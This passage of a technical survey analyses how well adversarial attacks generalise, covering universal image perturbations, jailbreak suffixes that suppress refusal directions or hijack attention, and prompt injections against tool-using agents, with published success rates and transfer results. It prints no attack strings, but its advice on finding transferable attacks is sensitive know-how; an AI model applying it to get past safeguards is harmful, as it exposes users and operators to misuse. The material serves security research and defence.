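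Finding the attack can be hard even when data are plentiful. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. This is a worst-case result, and practical searches often succeed.

### Related tasks count for less

The coin-toss argument assumed independent tasks. An exercise by Seldin shows what can happen without independence. In it, every task in the sample is a copy of one randomly drawn task, and the attack breaks half of all tasks. The measured success rate is then either 0% or 100%, so it is wrong by 50 points however large the sample is.

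Real collections of tasks are rarely this bad, but they often contain groups, such as rewordings of one request or questions made from one template. If the groups are independent of each other and equal in size, the attacker can safely treat each group as a single task. If the 10,500 tasks for the 20-token suffix come from 500 templates with 21 variants each, the guaranteed gap rises from 10 points to 46. The zero-failure guarantee shrinks even faster. If the 25 tasks in the earlier example are five requests with five versions each, the guarantee for the attack text falls from 44% to less than 2%.

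Counting groups rather than tasks is the most cautious approach. Survey statisticians use a milder correction, which divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 21 variants per group and a correlation of 0.3, the 10,500 tasks count as about 1,500 independent ones. This correction describes the variance of an average, so it gives a good estimate of the effective sample size but does not by itself give a guarantee.

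Repeated attempts at the same task also form a group. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so ten attempts at one task give a more precise measure of the attack's success on that task, but they still count as only one task. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) derives PAC-Bayes bounds for prompted models that treat the number of tasks and the number of samples per task as separate quantities. An attacker who has a fixed number of queries and wants an attack to work on new tasks will therefore usually do better to spread the queries over many different tasks.

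## How many tasks attackers have needed in experiments

Published experiments show how many tasks particular searches needed against particular models. Most used between 18 and 10,000 training tasks, far fewer than the bounds require, and the attacks still worked on many new tasks. How many new tasks an attack worked on depended at least as much on the search method as on the amount of data.

### Image networks: 500 to 10,000 images

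Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns for six image networks, including ResNet-152, from 10,000 ImageNet images, ten for each of the 1,000 classes. They did this for each of two ways of measuring a pattern's size, which gives 12 comparisons between training images and new ones. The patterns' success rate was at most 2.4 percentage points lower on new images, and in three of the 12 cases it was slightly higher.

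They then tried smaller training sets on one network, GoogLeNet. With 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the pattern still changed the label of more than 30% of new images, compared with 78.9% when they used 10,000 training images.

They also tried each pattern on the other five networks. Each row below names the network they used to compute the pattern, and each column names the network they attacked.

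| Pattern from | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.5% | 78.9% | 39.8% | 39.2% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| VGG-19 | 58.0% | 53.6% | 77.8% | 73.5% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 56.5% | 73.1% | 78.3% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| CaffeNet | 48.0% | 47.7% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
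| VGG-F | 47.4% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

On average, a pattern changed 84% of labels on its own network and 52% on the others. The success rate fell by 32 percentage points on a new network, but by at most about two on new images. Transfer also depended on direction. Patterns from VGG-16 changed 56.5% of GoogLeNet's labels, but patterns from GoogLeNet changed only 39.2% of VGG-16's.

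Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, used CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. They trained a generator network to produce patterns, using different fractions of the 50,000 training images. With 50 images, five per class, the network ResNet-101 got 17.1% of new images wrong, compared with about 6% without any attack. The error rose to 80.2% with 10,000 images and 85.1% with all 50,000. Hayes and Danezis conclude that the amount of data makes no significant difference, but their figures support that only for the upper part of the range.

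The patterns lost about 5 points when moved from VGG-19 to ResNet-101 (66.6% to 61.2%) and about 34 points when moved from ResNet-101 to VGG-19 (85.1% to 51.4%).

Later work showed that 500 images can be nearly enough if the search is better. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search that combines information from many small batches of images before each change to the pattern. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that computes the pattern against slightly altered copies of both the images and the network, so that the pattern cannot rely on their exact details. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on five networks, with 500 images and with 10,000. The table shows each method's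 success on new images, averaged over the five networks, when each pattern attacks the network it was computed on.

| Method | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2016 method | 27.1% | 69.4% |
| Generator network (2018) | 56.5% | 81.9% |
| Gradient search in batches (2020) | 60.4% | 91.7% |
| Search on altered images (2022) | 86.6% | 94.7% |
| Gradient aggregation (2023) | 77.9% | 94.5% |
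| Dynamic maximin (2025) | 92.3% | 95.9% |

The newest method does better with 500 images than the 2016 method does with 10,000. In separate runs by Liu and colleagues, gradient aggregation reached 78.6% with 500 images, about the same as the 79.0% the 2016 method reached with 10,000. Improving the search therefore had about the same effect as using twenty times as much data.

The comparison probably overstates the newer methods' advantage somewhat. On GoogLeNet with 500 images, both groups got only about 16% from the 2016 method, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported over 30%. With 10,000 images, Zhang and colleagues got 55.0% instead of the original 78.9%. Their version of the old method was evidently weaker than the original, or more sensitive to settings. But even the original figures are well below the 2025 method's.

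Both groups also tried intermediate numbers of images and found that success stops rising after a certain point. Extra images also hardly reduced the drop in success when patterns were moved to another network. With 500 images, the patterns of Zhang and colleagues changed 92.3% of labels on their own network and 59.4% on the other four, a drop of 33 points. With 10,000 images, they changed 95.9% and 64.3%, a drop of 32 points.

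The tables for these 500-image results report success only on new images, so they don't show why a figure is low. The pattern may have overfitted, meaning it worked on its training images for reasons peculiar to them, or the search may never have found a strong pattern. Telling the two apart requires the success rate on the training images as well.

### Multimodal models: 20 to 100 images

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report both rates in *Semantic Router*. They attacked three models that answer questions about images, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, by putting the same six-pixel-wide frame around every image. They assigned a different text to each of two image classes and counted a success only if the model's output exactly matched the text for that image's class. They trained on 10 to 50 images per class, or 20 to 100 in total. The table gives the success rate on new images.

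| Model | 20 images | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 53% | 58% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85% | 63% | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| InternVL3 | 65% | 98% | 90% | 100% | 98% |

Success on the training images was at least 92% in every case. The first figure for LLaVA is therefore a clear case of overfitting: the frame worked on all 20 training images and on 10% of new ones. A frame with a true success rate of 10% would work on 20 independent images in a row with a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. By the union bound, such a fluke becomes likely only if the search is in effect choosing among something like 10²⁰ frames. (The rates fit a test set of 40 images, so the true rate could be as high as 23%, which would lower the number to about 10¹³.)

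With the same frame size and number of images, the attack on Qwen2.5-VL reached 85%. The bound would be the same for both models because it depends on the attack class, not the target. The curves for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 also fall in places as the amount of data increases. Each test image counts for 2.5 points, and Li and colleagues give only one figure for each training set size, so some of these dips could be due to chance in the choice of training images. LLaVA's rise from 10% to 95% is far too large to be explained this way.

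Overfitting returned with five classes of image, each with its own text. The frame for LLaVA succeeded on 97% of training images but only 63% of new ones. The rates were 90% and 66% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 97% and 80% for InternVL3. With two classes and the same 50 images per class, the gap was at most two points for all three models.

### Text attacks and agents: about 20 tasks

The experiments on text used much smaller training sets, and none of those below varied the number of tasks, so they don't show how an attack's success changes with that number. Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024), in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, trained one suffix per language model on 20 instructions that the model should refuse and tested it on 50 others.

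| Model | 50 new instructions | 20 training instructions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 96% | 4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 55% | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 44% | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68% | 90% | 22 |

On every model, the success rate was between 4 and 22 points lower on new instructions than on the training ones. Twenty training instructions were therefore enough for most of the success to carry over. The size of these gaps is uncertain because the samples are small. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a single attack picked in advance could score 22 points or more above its true success rate on 20 tasks up to 14% of the time. In a second set of runs, with the randomness in the models' answers switched off, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo was higher on the new instructions (60%) than on the training ones (50%).

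In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email and banking software. A prompt injection is text planted in the data an agent reads so that the agent carries out an action for the attacker. Each task paired a user's request with an attacker's goal. They trained universal attacks on 18 such pairs from three simulated domains: office work, banking and the messaging service Slack. They then evaluated the attacks on 80 pairs, 20 from each of these domains and 20 from travel booking, which they had held out of training. The attacker's goal differed from pair to pair, but the optimized text around it stayed fixed.

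Experiments on the small open model Qwen3-4B compared a search over individual tokens with a search in which GPT-5 wrote readable candidates. The universal attacks succeeded in 24.1% of trials with the token search and 45.2% with the written candidates. When the same methods fitted a separate attack to each pair, the rates were 23.0% and 44.6%. Since universal risk cannot exceed robust error, perfect per-pair attacks would have done at least as well as the universal ones. The similar success rates therefore suggest that the per-pair searches often missed the best attack. They also show that an attacker with 18 training pairs can lose very little by not knowing the task in advance.

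As with images, a better search made a large difference on the same data. When Hofer and colleagues used the weaker GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write candidate attacks, the success rate of universal attacks against Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. For attacks fitted to one pair, it fell only from 44.6% to 36.6%.

They then sorted the results by how much the attacker had already seen: both halves of the pair, one half, neither half but a familiar domain, or nothing from the domain. On Qwen3-4B, the written attacks' success rate dropped little even in the held-out travel domain, while the token attacks' success rate dropped more. On GPT-5, the written attacks did at least as well on new combinations within the three training domains as on seen ones, but their success rate fell to 0% on travel.

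That fall began from a low level, since the overall success rate against GPT-5 was only 4.7%. For 30% of all pairs, at least one of four independent runs succeeded. If the 20 travel pairs were independent and as easy as the rest, the chance of no success on any of them would be below 0.1%. But the travel pairs share only four attacker goals. If all pairs with the same goal succeed or fail together, the chance of no success rises to about 24%. Travel may also be harder to attack. A plain instruction with no optimization worked on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in banking, but almost never in travel. The 0% suggests that attacks may not succeed outside the training domains, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

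In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) tested transfer between domains for two methods trained against GPT-5-nano with very different amounts of data. For the first, they trained each attack string on a single banking task with at most 260 queries, then tried strings from five such tasks on eight pairs drawn from all four domains. For comparison, they trained RL-Hammer, an earlier method that trains a language model to write attacks, on 114 banking tasks with a budget of 3,900 queries.

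| Model under attack | Strings trained on one task each | RL-Hammer, 114 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8% | 0.0% |

RL-Hammer's 25% on GPT-5-nano is two successes out of eight pairs. It succeeded on both banking pairs and failed on all six pairs from other domains. Training on many tasks from one domain therefore did not help it in the others, although eight pairs are too few for a precise rate.

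Factors other than distance from the training domain also affected success. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept a single attacker goal and tried the strings on all 16 banking user tasks. The strings succeeded 1.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 55.8% across the four domains. They did far worse even though they came from the banking domain, probably because that one goal was hard to achieve on that model. A test that varies the user's request but not the attacker's goal can therefore be badly unrepresentative, even with many tasks.

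### The measurements beside the bound

The last column of this table gives the number of tasks that the finite-class bound requires for a gap of 10 points with 95% confidence. For images, the bound counts every possible setting of the pixel values. For the suffixes of Jawad and colleagues, it assumes 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000, the size they use as an illustration. For the 30 tokens of Hofer and colleagues, it assumes a vocabulary of 32,000. A dash means the published tables give no comparable rate.

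| Experiment | Training tasks | Success in training | Success on new tasks | Tasks the bound requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, GoogLeNet | 500 | – | over 30% | 23 million |
| The same | 10,000 | 80.8% | 78.9% | 23 million |
| Hayes and Danezis, ResNet-101 | 50 | – | 17.1% | 468,000 |
| The same | 10,000 | – | 80.2% | 468,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, five networks | 500 | – | 78.6% | 23 million |
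| The same | 10,000 | – | 95.3% | 23 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, five networks | 500 | – | 92.3% | 23 million |
| The same | 10,000 | – | 95.9% | 23 million |
| Li and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | 20 | 100% | 10% | 5.9 million |
| The same | 100 | 96% | 95% | 5.9 million |
| Jawad and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | 20 | 95% | 90% | 4,800 |
| The same, Llama 2 7B | 20 | 44% | 25% | 4,800 |
| Hofer and colleagues, token search, Qwen3-4B | 18 | – | 24.1% (seen and new pairs together) | 15,700 |
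| The same, written attack, GPT-5, travel domain | 18 | – | 0% | No number applies |
| Chen and colleagues, five models, four domains | 1 | – | 10% to 56% | No number applies |

The bound is far larger than the measured gaps. With 10,000 ImageNet images, it allows a gap of about 480 percentage points, which is no restriction, while the largest measured gap was 2.4 points. The frame for LLaVA had a gap of about one point with 100 images, whereas the bound requires 5.9 million images to guarantee a gap of at most ten points. Even the worst overfitting in the table is consistent with a search among about 10²⁰ frames, whereas the full class contains about 10^51,000.

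More data usually reduced overfitting, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts more overfitting when the attack class is larger, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Li and colleagues compared the frame attack, which covers 7,056 pixels, with an attack confined to four small corner patches totaling 1,600 pixels. The results on LLaVA fit the prediction. With 20 training images, both attacks succeeded on every training image, but the corner attack reached 45% on new images and the frame attack only 10%. With 60 training images, the rates on new images were 88% and 58%. The pattern was much less clear on the other two models.

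Widening the frame had the opposite effect. With four classes of image on LLaVA, when the frame went from six pixels to eight, training success barely changed (97% and 94%), but success on new images rose from 64% to 93%. The wider frame contains every narrower one, so the bound on its gap is larger, but the measured gap fell from 33 percentage points to 1. The bound doesn't account for the strength of the available attacks, and a plausible reason for the smaller gap is that the wider frame allows stronger ones, so the search can succeed without exploiting peculiarities of the training images.

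The bound also has no term for how hard the task is. Going from two classes of image to five left the set of possible frames unchanged and raised the number of training images from 100 to 250, so the bound on the gap shrank. The measured gap on LLaVA, however, rose from 1 point to 34. This does not contradict the theorem, which only sets an upper limit, but it makes the bound a poor guide to which attacks will overfit.

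The results for text fit the theory better. Hofer and colleagues found that, at least on Qwen3-4B, token attacks lost more effectiveness on new tasks than written attacks did. The theory predicts a smaller loss for written attacks because a language-model prior gives readable text a higher probability than random tokens. The searches that produced the two kinds of attack also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

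Training on 18 or 20 tasks was often enough to find an attack that works elsewhere, but not to confirm that it does. Even for a single attack picked in advance, testing on 18 independent tasks leaves a margin of 29 percentage points on its success rate at 95% confidence. An attacker who needs to know the success rate has to test on more tasks, which usually takes much less computation than training on them. The universal token search of Hofer and colleagues took 21.9 hours on one graphics processor for 18 pairs, and 1.5 hours for a single pair. At the same rate per pair, a search over the 15,700 pairs that the bound requires would take more than two years, though scoring each candidate on only a sample of the pairs would be faster.

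### Reasons to distrust the success rates

Automated judges can inflate success rates. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score candidates during the search, but measured final success with a program that checks whether the agent carried out the action. The judge marked every real success as a success, but only 52.3% of the successes it marked on Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29.4% on GPT-5. A study that relied on this judge alone would have reported about twice the true success rate on Qwen3-4B and more than three times the true rate on GPT-5. Because the inflation was larger on GPT-5, the stronger model, the judge would also have made the two models look more alike than they are.

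Jawad and colleagues used a classifier with a stated accuracy of 92%, along with some checks by hand. Their headline measure counts an instruction as a success if the attack works in at least 20% of repeated tries, so an attack could score 90% while working in as few as 18% of all tries. Some of their percentages also do not match the stated sample sizes. For example, 44% of 20 instructions would be 8.8, and 25% of 50 would be 12.5.

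**Picking the best run** has a similar effect. The best attacks of Hofer and colleagues succeeded in under 5% of trials on GPT-5, but at least one of four universal runs succeeded on 30% of the pairs. The first figure measures single attempts, and the second measures what an attacker can achieve with four tries on each pair. The choice of test cases also matters. To test transfer to other models, Hofer and colleagues kept only 20 pairs on which the token search had already succeeded at least once. On those pairs, the per-pair attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on the original model, compared with 23.0% on the full set. Chen and colleagues likewise chose their five source tasks because the attacks on them had succeeded most often, so their transfer rates are for an attacker's better strings, not a typical one.

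**Near-duplicates** between training and test tasks make an attack look more general than it is. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment on frames from driving videos. Each category consisted of ten similar frames from one event, and they trained on half of them and tested on the other half. The attack on InternVL3 worked on 100% of the training frames and 61% of the test frames. Since the test frames show the same events as the training frames, success on a different road could be lower still. (The similar scenes also made the attack harder in one respect, because it had to tell them apart in order to produce the right text for each.)

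The agent experiments have a milder version of the problem. Hofer and colleagues combined nine user requests with six attacker goals to make their 18 training pairs, so the pairs carry less information than 18 independent tasks would. Instructions sampled from a single text benchmark can overlap too. If some of the 50 new instructions in the study by Jawad and colleagues were rewordings of the 20 training instructions, then part of the measured success came from tasks the attack had already been trained on.

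**These experiments attacked older models.** The five networks in the 2025 image study date from 2012 to 2015, so its results can be compared with earlier ones but provide little evidence about current vision systems. The text study attacked models from 2023 and 2024. The strongest target in any of these experiments was GPT-5, from 2025, which newer models have since replaced. The best attacks on it succeeded less than 5% of the time after training on 18 pairs. None of these experiments varied the number of training tasks against a model of that strength, so we don't know whether an attacker with 1,000 pairs would have done much better.

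## Why attacks carry over to new tasks and new models

The union bound allows each attack in a class to break its own arbitrary set of tasks. If a model fails on many inputs for the same internal reason, the attacks break largely the same tasks, and the attacker is in effect choosing from a much smaller class.

Suppose that each suffix lowers a single quantity inside a chat model by an amount that doesn't depend on the request, and that the model complies once the quantity falls below a threshold specific to that request. The roughly 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens then differ only in strength, like the levels of the brightening attack, and a gap of 0.1 requires 150 tasks instead of 10,500. If five such quantities matter, and ten levels of each describe a suffix well enough, the attacker is choosing among 100,000 kinds of suffix and needs about 730 tasks. Researchers have looked for this kind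 of structure in image networks and chat models.

### Boundaries that curve around many images

An image classifier divides the space of possible images into regions with different labels, separated by decision boundaries. A per-input attack can move each image by the shortest route across its nearest boundary, but a universal attack has to move every image by the same step. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) worked out which boundary shapes allow a short step to change the label of almost every image.

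They first assumed that the boundary is flat near each image. Suppose every image is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, and m directions are enough to describe the shortest routes there for all images. Then some step of length at most √(2.718·m)/δ changes the label of all but a fraction δ of images, if the attacker may either add or subtract it. The length of random noise needed to change labels grows instead with the square root of the number of pixel values, which is usually far larger than m. In a linear classifier, m is at most one less than the number of classes. But in deep networks the shortest routes typically span more directions than there are classes, which makes the bound too large to explain why such faint patterns work.

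Curvature makes shorter steps possible. An image might be at distance 1 from the nearest point on the boundary. In the plane that contains the image, that point and the direction of the attack, a step parallel to a straight boundary never crosses it. But if the boundary bends around the image, so that the image's region lies inside a circle of radius 5 touching the nearest point, a sideways step of length 3 is enough to reach the boundary.

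Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this picture into a second theorem. Suppose that, around almost every image, the boundary has curvature of at least κ in most directions of some m-dimensional subspace. Then there is a single step that changes nearly all labels, except for a share δ and a further share for the directions that are not curved enough. Its length is at most

√(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ.

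The number of pixel values does not appear in this formula. The proof also shows that a random vector from the subspace succeeds on average, so an attacker who knows the subspace hardly needs to search.

They tested this on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10 photographs. From 100 images they estimated the directions in which the boundary curved most, and it curved the same way on new images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length random noise would need. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images for a similar result. Locating the subspace was apparently most of the work of finding a universal attack, and 100 images were enough for that. A formal guarantee would still have to account for the attacker's choice of subspace, because that choice depended on the data.

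The 2016 algorithm does not use curvature, yet its patterns also pointed in directions where the boundary was strongly curved. In random directions, the boundary was nearly flat. Vectors from the curved subspace were almost unrelated to one another. This could explain why retraining a network on perturbed images had given it little protection, since protecting it in one direction leaves it vulnerable in many others.

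Training a network to have flat boundaries in the shared directions would test this account. If the account is right, the network should resist small universal attacks much better. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed such training but left it to future work. Their theorem shows that shared curvature is enough to make universal attacks possible, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

### Patterns that resemble the target class

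A rival explanation is that a universal perturbation works by adding a visual feature that the network associates with another class. Park and colleagues found some support for this in patterns that push every image towards one chosen class. When enlarged, these patterns contained recognizable pieces of that class, such as birds or dogs' heads. The patches that worked best on their own were also the easiest to recognize. The patterns also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, as one would expect of a picture of a bird, whereas per-input perturbations did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

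If the patterns carry real features of the class, another network should be able to learn the class from them. To test this, Park and colleagues added perturbations to images and relabelled each image with the class its perturbation targeted. They chose the target classes at random, so the perturbation was the only clue to the new label. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The network reached 74.5% when trained with per-input perturbations, but only 23.2% with universal ones.

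They also varied the number of images used to compute each perturbation.

| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Fitting a perturbation to more images therefore removed most of what another network could learn from it. Universal patterns also transferred less well than per-input ones to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16 network. This is a problem for the feature account as an explanation of transfer between models, but less so for transfer between images, because a feature that only one network responds to could still move every image across that network's decision boundary.

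Strong universal patterns that contained no features of their target class would be more direct evidence against the account. The unrelated vectors from the curved subspace only had to change the label, not produce a particular one, so they could carry features of several classes and may not be an example. The two accounts may also describe the same thing, since a boundary could curve around many images because the network responds strongly to some class feature in that direction. Comparing the curved subspace with the same network's class patterns would help settle this.

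### Refusal along a few directions

In a chat model, the shared cause of failure could be how the model represents refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, they found one direction on which refusal largely depended. Removing this direction from the activations made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A preliminary analysis suggested that adversarial suffixes suppress the same direction.

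This is close to the single quantity in the example at the start of the section. Arditi and colleagues needed little data to find it. They estimated it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and used 32 more of each to choose among candidate directions. But they changed the activations directly, while a text attacker can influence them only through the input, so a shared direction does not guarantee that some short text will push every request along it.

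Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, where every direction inside the cone controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53 to 66 degrees), and several pairs were almost at right angles. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off, with more refusals of harmful requests accompanied by more refusals of harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that the different kinds of refusal share a common core, and that components specific to each kind shape the style of the refusal.

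So the 2024 finding was too simple, but a handful of directions is still far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in a model's activations. An attack that acts on the common core should carry over from one kind of request to another.

In the single-direction version, suffixes differ only in strength, so a stronger suffix must break every request that a weaker one breaks. Finding two equally successful suffixes that break mostly different requests would rule out this version, but not the version with several directions.

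### Suffixes trained on a single instruction

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, trained 1,200 suffixes against Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, using only one harmful instruction for each suffix. They then tested every suffix on 741 instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. If the instructions are independent, then by the union bound, none of the 1,200 measured rates should be more than about 8 percentage points too high, with 95% confidence.

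No bound in the earlier sections gives a useful guarantee for a search on one task. With so little data, success on other tasks must come from the structure of the model and from the search. That success also varied a great deal between models. In a smaller experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues trained a separate suffix on each of ten instructions and compared these with one suffix trained on all ten together, which took about as much computation as the ten separate runs combined. They ran this comparison three times for each model.

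| Model | Average success of suffixes trained on one instruction | Share of them that beat the suffix trained on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 11.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 35.1% | 33.6% |

On Gemma, training on ten instructions always gave a better suffix. On the other two models, an attacker could often do better by training several suffixes on one instruction each and keeping the best. That attacker still needs more tasks to find out which suffix is best.

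Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the suffixes' effect to attention, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. A chat model's input has a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's text and the answer. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, almost all of 1,000 successful attacks failed. They also copied the attention outputs at these tokens from successful attacks into failed ones with the same instruction, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

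In a successful attack, the formatting tokens just before the answer took in most of their information from the suffix and very little from the request. If the request has so little influence where the answer begins, changing it should make little difference. This fits the finding that suffixes suppress the refusal direction, because a harmful request with little influence there would also trigger less refusal.

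The more a suffix dominated these tokens, the more instructions it tended to work on. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, so dominance rank accounts for about 30% of the variation in success rank. The researchers picked these suffixes to cover a wide range of success rates, which may have raised the correlation. However, the pattern also held when they measured dominance on a single random instruction, and when they used only attempts the model had refused. Dominance therefore seems to depend largely on the suffix rather than the request.

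Interventions are stronger evidence than the correlation. When Ben-Tov and colleagues made the search favour dominant suffixes, average success rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen. They also tried a defence that weakens the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the formatting tokens. It cut the success rate of a set of attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama, while scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two points.

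These attacks were not designed to get around the defence, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. The attacks that still succeeded may have worked in another way, or the defence may not have weakened the effect enough. A suffix that worked on most requests without dominating the formatting tokens would show that the mechanism is not necessary. Handwritten jailbreaks may already work differently, since they dominated these tokens less than the trained suffixes did.

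### Models as the sample

Moving the 2016 image patterns to a different network reduced their success much more than moving them to new images. An attacker who cannot use the real target therefore has a second learning problem, in which the examples are surrogate models. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a theory of this problem for per-input attacks in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They treat the N surrogates as draws from a source of models. The attacker wants an altered input with a high average loss over the whole source (a higher loss means a worse prediction), but picks the one with the highest average loss on the surrogates.

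Transferability error is the average loss of the best allowed attack minus that of the chosen attack, with both averages taken over the source. It is zero if no allowed attack would transfer better. An attack can have a small error and still transfer poorly, because even the best allowed attack may be weak.

For squared loss, an attack's average loss splits exactly into two parts:

average loss = (average prediction − correct answer)² + variance of the predictions.

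Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Increasing either one while the other stays the same reduces the transferability error, so they advise attackers to choose strong and diverse surrogates.

An attack can cause a higher average loss, and so have a smaller transferability error, yet break fewer models. Suppose the correct answer is +1 and a model fails if its output is negative. If an attack produces outputs of −0.5 and +0.5 on two models, the average loss is 1.25, of which 0.25 is diversity, and one model fails. If another attack produces −0.1 on both, the average loss is only 1.21, but both models fail.

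Yao and colleagues also bound the error. If the surrogates are independent and the loss is between 0 and β, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

transferability error ≤ 4R + 6β·√(ln(5.66/δ) / N).

R is a Rademacher complexity, which here measures how closely an attack's losses on the surrogates could match random noise. For standard fully connected networks, the limit on R also falls as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of surrogates halves the whole bound.

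The constants are so large that, with β = 1 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 3 for 18 surrogates, even though the error can never exceed 1. Getting that term down to 0.1 takes about 17,000 surrogates, or about 9,100 with a better choice of a free constant in the theorem. As with tasks, the bound shows the direction of the effect but requires far more examples than attackers use.

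Surrogates are rarely independent, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. An attacker learns little more from ten slightly different copies of one model than from a single copy. The general theorem includes a penalty for dependence. If the logarithm of that penalty grows in proportion to the number of surrogates, adding more surrogates does not bring the bound down to zero.

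Yao and colleagues trained 54 small image classifiers, using six architectures with nine training settings each. They used up to 18 of these at a time as surrogates to attack a larger network, ResNet-18. More surrogates gave a higher success rate on all three datasets. Diversity contributed little. On CIFAR-10, it was about 100 times smaller than vulnerability. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of surrogates, because the researchers added fully connected networks first and convolutional ones later. The later surrogates were therefore more like ResNet-18, which is also convolutional.

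The theory's weakest assumption is that the target comes from the same source as the surrogates. Yao and colleagues defend it by taking the source to be all models with a low error rate. But two models can both have low error rates without being drawn from the same distribution. An attacker's surrogates are public models, whereas the target may have different training data, extra safety training, or training against attacks that worked on those models. Their own ResNet-18 was not drawn from the surrogates' source either, since none of the 54 classifiers had its architecture. Attacks still transferred, which is encouraging for the attacker, but the theorem does not explain why.

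Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers an average over models. Suppose a finished attack breaks all ten of ten new, independently drawn surrogates. The zero-failure formula then gives 95% confidence that it breaks at least 74% of models from that source. But the attacker usually wants to break one particular model, which could be among the rest.

### Transfer between language models

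*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on copies of six popular websites. It combined 35 injection templates with 18 user tasks and ran all 630 combinations on six models. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked the planted button or link. The last two columns show how often the injections that succeeded against GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 also succeeded against each model.

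| Model under attack | All 630 injections | The 80 that broke GPT-5 | The 273 that broke DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | – | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 73.8% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 90.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 81.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 78.8% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 88.8% | – |

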